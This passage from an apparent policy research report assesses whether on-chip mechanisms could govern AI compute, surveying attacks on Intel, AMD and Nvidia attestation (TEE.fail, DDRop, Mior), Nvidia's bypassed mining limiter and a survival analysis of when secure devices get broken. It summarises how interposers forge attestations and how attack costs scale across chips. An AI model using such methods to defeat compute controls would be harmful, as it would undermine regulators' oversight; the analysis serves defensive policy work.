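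The GPU's attestation was accurate and its signature was valid, but the customer also needed to know that the GPU was in the server doing the work. Only the processor's attestation could establish that. The researchers explained in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* that Nvidia's system uses the protected virtual machine as its trust anchor. An on-chip mechanism that relied on the server's processor in the same way would be no more secure than that processor, however well protected the AI chip's own key was.

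Genuine attestations can mislead in other ways. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that a group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a customer's encrypted connection from the machine the customer had checked to a compromised one. The group tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected the system WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI. Sakurai thinks that the danger is narrower than it sounds, and that well-designed versions fail only if the attacker has already stolen a private key, which usually means a physical attack on one of the machines.

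### Why the vendors didn't fix it

Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that the researchers notified Intel in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists three affected generations of Xeon server processors and says that Intel still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. A month earlier, Intel had responded to Battering RAM by pointing to an extra encryption feature in some Xeon processors and urging customers to protect their machines physically.

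The companies could have done little for processors they had already sold. The circuits that encrypt memory are part of the silicon, and Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update can't change how they work. Replacing the keys wouldn't help for long either, because an owner with an interposer could extract the new ones in the same way. A lasting repair would require new processors whose encryption varies with every write, as it did in the PC version of SGX. Intel discontinued that version partly because it was slow. In 2026, Sakurai considered it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

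### New attacks in 2026

In September 2026, some of the Battering RAM researchers and several new colleagues published *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), an attack on DDR5 servers that went further than TEE.fail. It exploits the missing freshness guarantee by using an interposer to drop selected writes to memory, so that the processor keeps using old data. The parts cost $159, excluding labour and development. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an observant operator might notice, but this one runs at full speed.

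On Intel servers, DDRop let the researchers forge an attestation without stealing a key. When TDX starts a virtual machine, it records a digital fingerprint of the software and later includes that fingerprint in its attestations. The researchers replaced the fingerprint of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one. TDX then signed the false attestation with its genuine key, and the attestation passed verification.

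TDX has an optional stronger mode that prevents DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but it doesn't stop an operator from falsifying the fingerprint of his own virtual machine. The mode is a real improvement for cloud customers but would offer a regulator much less, because the owner of a regulated machine needs to falsify only the statements about that machine. Measures that catch copied keys, such as looking for one identity in two places, wouldn't reveal this forgery either.

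*DDRop* says the researchers informed Intel and AMD in advance. The researchers have released the designs and the attack code, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

Two attacks on AMD processors followed in November. A team at ETH Zurich developed the first, Mior, which requires no interposer. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls it a software-only attack, though the operator must control the server's start-up firmware and have a device such as a graphics card installed. At start-up, AMD's security processor normally fills in a table that records which virtual machine owns each part of memory. Mior leaves part of the table blank. The team could then read and change protected memory, and the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team made a malicious virtual machine produce attestations that described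 a harmless one.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) notes that some of the same researchers had corrupted this table in two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked. Mior exploits a separate flaw, so the fix for Fabricked didn't prevent it. The team tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, but thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable.

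In the second attack, Skyfall, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google used a side channel to recover a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine in a test. *SKYFALL* reports that the method also exposed AMD's decrypted microcode and builds on a group of flaws that AMD had tried to fix. Those flaws became public in July 2025.

AMD promises to prevent attacks like Mior and Skyfall, unlike the interposer attacks, so it is fixing them. It dated its firmware and microcode fixes 12 August 2026, but The Hacker News reported in mid-November that AMD would not send server makers the accompanying platform firmware until November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers then have to get the update from their server's manufacturer. The delays that van Schaik and colleagues criticised in 2022 are evidently still a problem.

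### Checking who has the machine

The WireTap researchers advised blockchain networks to stop admitting arbitrary machines based on attestation alone. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had extra controls on who could join or added them afterwards. Some now accept only processors on an approved list. Others require evidence that the machine is in a professional data centre, where guards make it harder for an outsider to install an interposer.

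An ordinary attestation doesn't contain that evidence. Google, for example, publishes the start-up firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the Ritual developer pointed out that he could run it on a server in his basement and get an Intel attestation that looked just like one from Google's cloud. When he wrote, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds added a signature of their own, and Google was reportedly working on a way to do the same.

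Intel's answer is the Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. Each Intel server has an identity number that also appears in its attestations. The owner, or someone acting for it, signs a certificate that links this number to the owner's name. A verifier checks the attestation as usual and then looks for a certificate with a matching number. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) set out the format in July in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* and said that Intel had released open-source tools for creating and checking the endorsements.

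An endorsement is only as reliable as the organisation that signs it, and Intel leaves each verifier to decide which signers to trust. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Signers are supposed to keep the period of validity short, but Intel's tool sets it to five years by default. Bronk and colleagues recommend resetting a server when it changes owners, which gives it a new identity number and makes the old endorsement useless. If the seller skipped the reset, the server would still appear to belong to its former owner.

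Sakurai proposed a similar scheme that also covers AMD processors and lets the organisation revoke endorsements itself. It adds only a few milliseconds to each check. He argued that such a scheme still works even if someone steals an attestation key. The vendor's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from, so a thief who extracts the key from his own processor can't use it to imitate one on the approved list.

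The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that includes several blockchain companies, relies less on what the owner claims. Its members verify where a processor is housed and record the result in a shared registry. Each addition requires a majority vote. In early 2026 only the most basic level of verification was in operation, in which people confirm in person that a provider controls a specific machine. The Ritual developer doubted that this could work at scale, because someone has to check every processor.

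A planned higher level would replace some of the visits with cryptography. It draws on a design in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) that links the processor's attestation to a Trusted Platform Module that the cloud provider has certified. Sakurai objects that this also brings in the module's weaknesses, such as the timing flaws that Moghimi and colleagues found in 2019.

All of these schemes assume that the organisation running the data centre won't attack its own machines. A bank renting servers from a large cloud provider can reasonably assume that, and perhaps a regulator could too, if a trusted provider housed the AI chips and rented them to the company under scrutiny. But if that company runs the data centre itself, its signature on an ownership endorsement proves little, and its guards would protect anyone installing an interposer. The regulator would then need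 its own witnesses to ensure that nobody tampered with the machines between visits.

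## 2018 to 2026: Nvidia's own locks and the keys in its AI chips

Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, so an on-chip mechanism would probably depend on its engineers and its keys. Its data-centre GPUs first offered a trusted execution environment in the Hopper generation. Before Hopper, the company had tried to stop owners of its mobile processors from running unapproved software and owners of its graphics cards from mining cryptocurrency at full speed. It also had to guard its own signing keys.

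### The Tegra start-up flaw

The 2018 Nintendo Switch hack broke the security of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the console's main chip. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported on 23 April that Kate Temkin, of the hacking project ReSwitched, had released code that exploited a mistake in the chip's permanent start-up program. Other Tegra processors had the same mistake. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, a US government record, describes the affected chips as released before 2016, so chips with the flaw had been on the market for more than two years. SecurityWeek reported that Temkin had accepted no reward and that other groups probably knew of the flaw too.

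The attack was a physical bypass, but it made extraction possible. Temkin explained in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that an attacker gained control before the chip's other protections took effect, and could then read secrets burned into its fuses, the microscopic links in which a factory stores permanent data. Nvidia had kept the start-up code secret, but more than one group found the mistake in it. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, notes that the mistake could be fixed only in newly manufactured consoles.

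Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also keep their most important key in fuses. Their design differs from the Tegra's, but the Tegra shows that a mistake in start-up software can expose a key stored in fuses, no matter how hard the fuses themselves are to read.

### The mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were competing with gamers for Nvidia's graphics cards. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on 18 February that Nvidia's next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. This limiter is the closest precedent among Nvidia's earlier products for an on-chip mechanism to govern AI compute, because the company was trying to control what buyers computed on cards they owned.

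The limiter relied partly on the driver, the software a computer uses to control the card. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* warned that miners would need to hack only one driver, which every owner could then use. An Nvidia spokesman replied that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

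The card went on sale on 25 February. After several false alarms, Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, reported on 16 March that some miners had restored full speed using Nvidia's own test driver. In a statement quoted in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, the company said that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and had been withdrawn.

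The handshake presumably worked as Nvidia intended, since the driver it accepted came from Nvidia. A signature shows who approved software, but not whether they meant to release it. Offline licensing has the same weakness, because one signed firmware version that omits the licence check could let every chip that accepts it run without a licence.

Nvidia restored the limiter in a later driver and, as XDA Developers' *NVIDIA’s new GeForce drivers reinstate Ethereum cryptocurrency mining limit* reported, made new RTX 3060 cards require that version or a newer one. New cards therefore couldn't use the withdrawn driver, but owners of older cards could presumably keep using it.

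In May 2021 Nvidia added the limiter to more of its cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* describes how mining software gradually got around it over the following year. One program recovered up to 70% of a card's full mining speed, and another used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a mining-software company, announced it could remove the limit completely on some cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

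All of these were bypasses, and there is no sign that anyone extracted a key. They spread as downloads, so an owner needed no skill or equipment.

Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes didn't mention the change. In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, the new driver raised one card's mining rate on a similar currency from 75 to 103 million calculations a second, which was still far from profitable.

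The limiter is weak evidence about Nvidia's hardware security, since nobody needed to attack the hardware. It is better evidence about incentives, because miners could earn money from every card they unlocked, and a company with a commercial interest completed the bypass in about a year.

### The stolen signing certificates

In early 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ announced that it had stolen a terabyte of data from Nvidia. It began publishing the data after failing to agree on a ransom, according to TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware*. The first 20 gigabytes included two code-signing certificates, which Nvidia had used to show that drivers and other programs came from it. Criminals soon used them to sign malware.

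HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* explained that the certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. The expiry dates therefore gave no protection. A consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* expected Microsoft to revoke the certificates soon, so Microsoft had not yet revoked them when the malware was already circulating.

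Lapsus$ stole the certificates from Nvidia's network and did not attack a chip. The certificates were for signing software, not for identifying GPUs. But Nvidia also holds the keys it uses to certify its GPUs, and a similar theft could expose those. Lapsus$ also took source code, which could help anyone looking for flaws in products whose designs Nvidia keeps secret.

### What the data-centre GPUs contain

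Nvidia calls its trusted execution environment for GPUs confidential computing. Nvidia gave early customers access to it in July 2023 on the H100, the first Hopper product, and made it generally available in February 2024. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also has it.

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists the protections the company had been adding for several generations. The V100 checked that its firmware was authentic. The T4 encrypted the firmware so that attackers couldn't easily search it for flaws. Servers with Ampere, the next generation, added a separate chip that checked whether Nvidia had revoked the firmware.

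Each H100 also has its own identity key. According to Nertney, Nvidia burns the private key into the chip's fuses at manufacture, keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key. This implies that copies exist outside the chip for a time. O'Gara and colleagues recommend instead that a chip generate its own key, so that no copy ever exists. Outsiders have to trust that Nvidia and its suppliers destroy the copies, which a government might be unwilling to do after the Gemalto thefts.

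Inside the GPU, access to the key is narrow. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that Blackwell never exposes its fused signing key to software, firmware or the host computer. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study by IBM and Ohio State University, concluded that on the H100 only a small security processor called SEC2 can use the identity key. The GPU signs its attestations with a second key, and the process works like this:

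1. When the GPU resets, it derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for this new key.
2. The verifier sends a random number. The GPU returns a signed report containing 64 measurements, which are digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates, from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
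4. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's published reference values for that version of the driver and firmware.

Customers can leave the checking to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which also rejects a random number it has already seen from the same GPU. They can instead do the checks themselves on a network without internet access, but Nertney warns that their revocation data may then be out of date.

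A firmware update therefore changes the attestation key, much as it does on Intel and AMD processors, but the identity key is permanent. Someone who copied the identity key could still use it to certify new attestation keys after an update. To stop them, Nvidia would have to discover the copy and then revoke that GPU's certificate.

A more basic problem for a regulator is that the owner can switch confidential computing off and use the GPU normally, so the current design works only for owners who are willing to prove something. Even with the feature on, NVIDIA says attestation typically happens only once, at start-up.

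The GPU also still depends on the server's processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks an Intel attestation together with Nvidia's, the pairing that the TEE.fail researchers exploited.

### The attacks Nvidia leaves out

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, along with attacks that only stop the system from working. As an example of an excluded physical attack, Gu and colleagues give opening the GPU's package to probe its internal connections or memory, which they consider technically difficult and very likely to ruin the chip.

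That risk matters less to an owner with thousands of GPUs, who could accept ruining some of them. A key copied from a chip would also remain usable after the chip stopped working, until somebody revoked it.

Nvidia promises protection against "basic physical attacks", such as an interposer on the connection between the processor and the GPU. Its GPUs have substantial advantages over the server processors. The GPU encrypts everything it sends over that connection and never encrypts two messages the same way, so repeated data doesn't produce the repeated patterns that undermined Intel's and AMD's memory encryption. The GPU's memory is inside the same package as the chip, which leaves no slot for an interposer like the ones used against server memory.

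But Nertney and Mandakolathur also say the design should withstand attacks that use interposers on ordinary server memory. Nvidia can't ensure that by itself, because it leaves the encryption of that memory to the processor makers, and both Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their promises. The white paper is dated 14 August 2025, about two and a half months before TEE.fail appeared.

### What outsiders can inspect

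To check whether confidential computing on the H100 was as secure as Nvidia claimed, Gu and colleagues first had to work out how it operated. Nvidia publishes few technical details, keeps most of the relevant components closed and has built the feature on a complicated older system. The researchers could watch Nvidia's open-source drivers run and intercept some of what the closed software did. They couldn't observe the firmware inside the GPU, so they inferred its behaviour and compared their conclusions with Nvidia's patents.

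Public sources disagreed about which processor inside the GPU handles attestation. The patents gave the job to SEC2, but a talk at an Nvidia conference had attributed it to a different processor. Gu and colleagues thought that Nvidia had probably moved the function as the design evolved, and that it made no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted area. Outside experts still could not settle which part of the chip signs its attestations.

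In one experiment, the researchers tested the barrier that is supposed to hide the GPU's control registers from the host computer. Registers are small storage locations that hold settings and status information. They read about 4.2 million locations with confidential computing off and again with it on. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Without documentation, the researchers couldn't tell whether those 1,042 revealed anything important, or whether a zero meant that a register was protected or didn't exist.

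They also examined six routes by which data travels between the processor and the GPU. Encryption generally protected the data, but not all the information that accompanied it. On one route, a hostile operator could follow the progress of commands to the GPU and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. This could matter more than a leak for proof of computation, since the verifier needs to know that the GPU did the work it was asked to do. The code for the route used by CUDA, Nvidia's standard software for running programs on its GPUs, was closed, and the researchers rated that route's security as unknown.

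None of these findings exposed the identity key, and the researchers reported all of them to Nvidia. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) concluded in their conference presentation that the proprietary components still made security analysis difficult.

Nvidia's secrecy probably does slow attackers down, but it also slows the people who would report what they found, as Infineon's secrecy probably did.

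### No published extraction of a GPU's fused key

A search of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no report of anyone extracting a data-centre GPU's fused key. Gu and colleagues mention no such extraction in their overview of attacks on GPUs. But the search did not cover news reports or conference talks, and hackers announced several of the console breaks at conferences.

Memory-corruption attacks on Nvidia's graphics cards in 2025 and 2026 compromised integrity. Schneier (2026) describes versions that took control of the whole host computer in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. *GPUBreach* (2026) also reports recovering another program's private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, but that key was in the card's ordinary memory and was unrelated to the keys fused into a chip.

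The lack of a published extraction is weak evidence that the fused keys are safe. Nvidia has offered confidential computing to all its customers for less than three years. The Xbox 360 had been on sale for almost six years when GliGli published his fault-injection attack, and the flaw in the Infineon chips used in YubiKeys went unreported for 14 years.

Few researchers can afford to practise on these GPUs, whereas console hackers can buy second-hand machines and ruin a few. Hobbyists also have little reason to try.

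Those who do want to defeat GPU attestation have found it easier to attack the server's processor, as TEE.fail did. The GPU's own key would become a much more attractive target if Intel and AMD blocked such attacks, or if a regulator began to rely on that key alone.

The attackers with the most to gain, such as states, would be the least likely to publish. Nvidia could get better evidence by running a public contest like Raspberry Pi's, but the prize would have to be far larger than $20,000 to attract the kind of team a determined owner could hire.

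## What the record shows about time, cost and attackers

The case for optimism about tamper resistance rested largely on recent iPhones, and it weakened in June 2026. The 2018 and 2019 models didn't have the start-up flaw that axi0mX published in September 2019, and Trail of Bits advised journalists, activists and politicians to upgrade to them in *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019). On 18 June 2026, Paradigm Shift published an attack on the permanent start-up program in those models' chips. *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* (Paganini, 2026) explains that Apple can't patch it. *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips opens the door* (Belic, 2026) describes Paradigm Shift as a company that sells hacking tools to government agencies.

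The table below adds this case to the earlier ones. "Each" means an attacker has to repeat the work on every device, and "all" means one successful attack works on every device. Some products have two rows because attackers broke them in two different ways.

| Product | Launch | First public break | Years | Attacker | Published cost | Each or all | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirecTV first card | 1994 | by March 1996 | under 2 | pirates | none | all | new card |
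| DirecTV H card | late 1996 | early 1997 | under 1 | pirates | none | each | disabling signal, new card |
| Clipper chip | 1993 | 1994 | about 1 | Blaze | none | all | different chip |
| IBM 4758, banking software | by 1999 | 2001 | about 2 | Cambridge group | $995 circuit board | all | patches |
| IBM 4758, hardware | by 1999 | none by 2020 | 21+ | – | – | – | – |
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | May 2002 | 0.5 | Huang | about $50 a board | all | new key in later consoles |
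| Xbox 360, software | Nov 2005 | Dec 2006 | 1.1 | anonymous hacker | none | all | patch |
| Xbox 360, hardware | Nov 2005 | Aug 2011 | 5.8 | GliGli | none | each | none by update |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | Dec 2007 | 1.1 | bushing and colleagues | none | all | updates, corrected consoles |
| PlayStation 3, hypervisor | Nov 2006 | early 2010 | just over 3 | Hotz | none | each | Linux support removed |
| PlayStation 3, signing keys | Nov 2006 | Dec 2010 | 4.1 | fail0verflow | none | all | no full repair |
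| Infineon TPM | unknown | Feb 2010 | unknown | Tarnovsky | $70,000 microscope, six months | each | none announced |
| Infineon RSA library | 2012 or earlier | 2017 | 5 or more | university team | $20,000–40,000 per common key | each | updates, revocation |
| iPhones of 2011–2017 | from 2011 | Sept 2019 | 2 to 8 | axi0mX | none | each | newer chips |
| Xbox One, 2013 model | Nov 2013 | March 2026 | 12.3 | Gaasedelen | none | each | later models |
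| Intel SGX | 2015 | Aug 2018 | almost 3 | Van Bulck and colleagues | software only | all | microcode, new keys |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1.1 | hobbyist groups | none | each | corrected chip |
| AMD EPYC, first generation | 2017 | 2019 | about 2 | Buhren and colleagues | none | each | new design |
| Google Titan | July 2018 | Jan 2021 | 2.5 | NinjaLab | up to $12,000 | each | replace the device |
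| YubiKey 5 | 2018 | 2024 | about 6 | NinjaLab | about €10,000 | each | newly made devices only |
| iPhones of 2018–2019 | Sept 2018 | June 2026 | 7.8 | Paradigm Shift | none | each | newer chips |
| PlayStation 5 (unconfirmed) | Nov 2020 | Dec 2025 | 5.1 | unknown | none | all | new keys in future chips |
| Nvidia mining limiter | Feb 2021 | March 2021 | under 0.1 | miners, using Nvidia's driver | nothing | all | later driver |
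| AMD SEV-SNP | March 2021 | Aug 2021 | 0.4 | Buhren and colleagues | none | each | none by update |
| Intel TDX | 2023 | Oct 2025 | 2 to 3 | TEE.fail group | under $1,000 | each | declared out of scope |
| Nvidia H100, fused key | Feb 2024 | none by Dec 2026 | 2.8+ | – | – | – | – |
| Raspberry Pi RP2350 | Aug 2024 | Jan 2025 | 0.4 | four contest entries | $20,000 prize each | each | revised chip |

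Most published attack costs cover equipment but leave out months of skilled work. Published figures for repair costs are even less complete. DirecTV could mail out replacement cards worth less than $10 each. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

### Counting the devices that nobody has broken

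Averaging the "years" column would be misleading because devices that are still unbroken have no final number to enter, and leaving them out makes security look worse than it is. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. They know only the minimum time each of those patients survived, so they treat these cases as unfinished observations.

The usual method for handling unfinished observations is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. Let *n* be the number of devices still unbroken and under observation just before a break, and *d* the number broken at that moment. The share that gets through is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated chance that a device lasts beyond time *t*:

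*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₖ/*n*ₖ)

Here *k* is the last break up to time *t*. An unbroken device counts towards *n* for as long as anyone has observed it, then drops out without lowering *S*.

The calculation below uses twelve of the cases. It counts only breaks that the maker couldn't fix by updating devices already sold, since those matter most for a chip that is expensive to replace. The IBM 4758 counts as unbroken because IBM could patch its software.

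| Years since launch | Device | Under observation | Breaks | Still unbroken afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | RP2350, SEV-SNP | 12 | 2 | 83% |
| 0.5 | Xbox | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| 1.1 | Nintendo Switch | 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 2.5 | Google Titan | 8 | 1 | 58% |
| 2.8 | Nvidia H100 (unfinished) | 7 | 0 | 58% |
| 4.1 | PlayStation 3 | 6 | 1 | 49% |
| 5.8 | Xbox 360 | 5 | 1 | 39% |
| 6.0 | YubiKey 5 | 4 | 1 | 29% |
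| 7.8 | iPhones of 2018–2019 | 3 | 1 | 19% |
| 12.3 | Xbox One | 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 21 | IBM 4758 (unfinished) | 1 | 0 | 10% |

Attackers had broken two of the twelve devices by 0.4 years, leaving an estimated 83% (10/12) unbroken. The H100 was still unbroken when its record ended at 2.8 years, so it isn't counted after that. Six devices remained when the PlayStation 3 was broken at 4.1 years, which lowered the estimate from 58% to 49% (58% × 5/6). The median time to a break is therefore 4.1 years. Leaving out the two unbroken devices would have given a median of 3.3 years.

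It is uncertain how long AI chips will stay in service. If they are used for five years, then on these figures a design would have a 49% chance of going that long without an unrepairable public break. But those five years are counted from the day the first chip goes on sale. If a customer buys a chip two years after launch and uses it for five, the design has to remain unbroken for seven years, and the estimated chance of that is 29%.

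### Why these percentages are only an illustration

With only twelve devices, the standard error formula for this method puts the five-year figure anywhere from about 20% to 78%. Even that range assumes the devices were a random sample, which they were not.

*GAUGE* (2026), a paper on measuring cryptographic security, applies the Kaplan-Meier method to 22 mathematical assumptions behind ciphers and signatures, ten of which researchers had broken. It treats ten breaks as enough to demonstrate the method but not to support statistical conclusions. It also allows for clusters of breaks, which occur when one new technique defeats several schemes, and it separates families that fail for different reasons. The same cautions apply to the twelve devices here. NinjaLab broke two of them with side channels, fault injection accounts for several others, and a one-dollar controller has little in common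 with a bank's security module.

The ten broken assumptions in *GAUGE* lasted between 6 and 22 years, but attackers broke four of the twelve devices within about thirteen months. The comparison is rough, but it fits the earlier cases, in which attackers usually exploited the device or its code and rarely defeated the underlying mathematics.

The definition of a break matters as much as the sample size. If repairable breaks counted too, the Xbox 360 would drop from 5.8 years to 1.1 and the IBM 4758 from more than 21 years to about 2. Those two changes alone would cut the median to about two years. The starting date is also debatable. The Switch lasted 1.1 years from its own launch, but Nvidia chips with the same flaw had been on the market for more than two years by then.

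The method also assumes that a device which drops out unbroken faced the same risk of being broken as the ones that stayed in. That is doubtful for the IBM 4758, since researchers lose interest in old products. For a successful AI chip, the risk might instead grow over time, because attacking it becomes more worthwhile as more people own it.

### What never gets published

Breaks that stay secret make devices look more durable than they are. The best evidence on how long such secrets last comes from software. A private research group gave RAND data on 207 software flaws and the attacks built on them, covering 2002 to 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon used the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate how long such flaws remained unknown to the public. The average was 6.9 years, with a quarter becoming public within about 18 months and another quarter lasting more than nine and a half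 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only 5.7% of the group's stock. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the public still didn't know about 40% of the flaws when the study came out.

Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections of data, so subtracting 6.9 years from every date in the table would be wrong. But each date is the latest that the first break could have happened, and a capable state may have succeeded years earlier. Paradigm Shift's business gives it a reason to keep flaws private, so someone may have broken those iPhones before June 2026.

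Publishing a flaw pays comparatively little. Baker and colleagues found that bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of flaws, rarely exceed $100,000 even for critical hardware flaws. Zerodium's top price for an iPhone attack was twenty times that. Hardware makers also find many flaws themselves. Intel said its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024.

Unreported failures produce the opposite error. A team that spends a year on a chip without breaking it usually has nothing to present at a conference, so the public hears mostly about the chips that were broken. The Xbox One is a partial exception. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* mentions that other researchers had tried and failed before Gaasedelen succeeded, though those failures got little attention until then.

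The sample also consists of well-known devices and leaves out chips with ordinary histories. Most of the devices became well known because somebody broke them, which makes the whole class look weaker than it is. A few, such as the Xbox One and the IBM 4758, became well known because they resisted attack for so long.

Some devices spent years on the market without anyone seriously trying to break them, so that time is not evidence that they resist attack. The RP2350 is one of the few entries whose recorded time starts when the attacks did, because a prize for breaking it was on offer from the day of release.

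These errors don't cancel out in any way that anyone can calculate. For an AI chip, the secret breaks are probably the most serious.

### The cost of the first chip and the cost of the rest

The time to a first break says little about whether an owner could unlock a whole data centre. That depends on what it costs to repeat the attack. If *F* is the cost of the first break, *N* the number of chips, and *m* the cost of applying the attack to each one, then

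cost per chip = *F*/*N* + *m*

In an example with invented figures, the first break costs $5 million, and each chip then costs $2,000 in labour and equipment. The owner gains $10,000 from each chip that escapes control.

| Chips | First break, per chip | Work on each chip | Total per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000,000 | $2,000 | $5,002,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
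| 10,000 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |

The attack pays once the owner has more than 5,000,000 ÷ (10,000 − 2,000) = 625 chips, because the total cost per chip then falls below $10,000. If the designers make the first break ten times as expensive, the owner needs more than 6,250 chips to profit, so an owner with 10,000 would still go ahead. If they instead raise the cost of the work on each chip to $12,000, the attack never pays, however many chips the owner has. Against a large owner, *m* therefore matters more than *F*.

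The value of *m* should include the cost of chips that the attack destroys. If one attempt in ten ruins a $30,000 chip, the attacker loses one chip for every nine successes, which adds about $3,300 to the cost of each success.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed mechanisms, relies on a high *m*. It argues that physical attacks "do not scale", since editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time would be economically implausible even for highly capable attackers. On this view, protection is good enough if it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for most attackers and leaves evidence for inspectors when the strongest ones try. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) similarly suggests that an imperfect enclosure can be a strong deterrent if opening it is expensive or likely to destroy the chip.

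The argument is sound for attacks that require opening every chip, but attackers have often used an expensive first break to find a cheap second method, as Kömmerling and Kuhn saw with pay-television cards. *Tamper Resistance* similarly notes that once someone has understood one smartcard of a given type, cloning another costs only as much as reading out its memory. TEE.fail took minutes per server once the equipment existed. Anderson says the real question will be how to stop attacks from scaling.

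Giving each device its own key is the basic way to keep *m* high. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019), a paper on programmable chips, explains that an attacker's effort then grows in proportion to the number of devices. If devices share a key, extracting it from one is enough to attack the rest, and *m* falls almost to zero. A software bypass has the same effect without revealing any key, as with the downloads that defeated Nvidia's mining limiter. Even a device key helps only if verifiers check which device is answering, and TEE.fail showed that many didn't.

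Publishing an attack lowers *F* for everyone who uses it later. A hobbyist or university may pay for the first break and release the design, so a smuggler pays little more than *m*. Many small owners can also buy the method from one supplier, as pirates did with altered television cards. In both cases, *N* is the number of chips in the whole market, which may be far larger than any single owner's stock.

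Some designers have started to plan for an attacker of this size. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) assumes a clandestine project with $1 billion that wants to unlock chips in bulk. That budget allows $10,000 per chip for 100,000 chips. The proposal would put many separate checking circuits on every chip, so that an attacker using fault injection would have to disturb thousands of them. If it worked as intended, it would raise *m* as well as *F*.

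O'Gara and colleagues also consider attackers' budgets, and call a measure "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker can afford to defeat it. By that standard, the same chip could be tamper-proof against a smuggler with 100 chips but only tamper-resistant against a company with 10,000.

### Which cases resemble an AI chip

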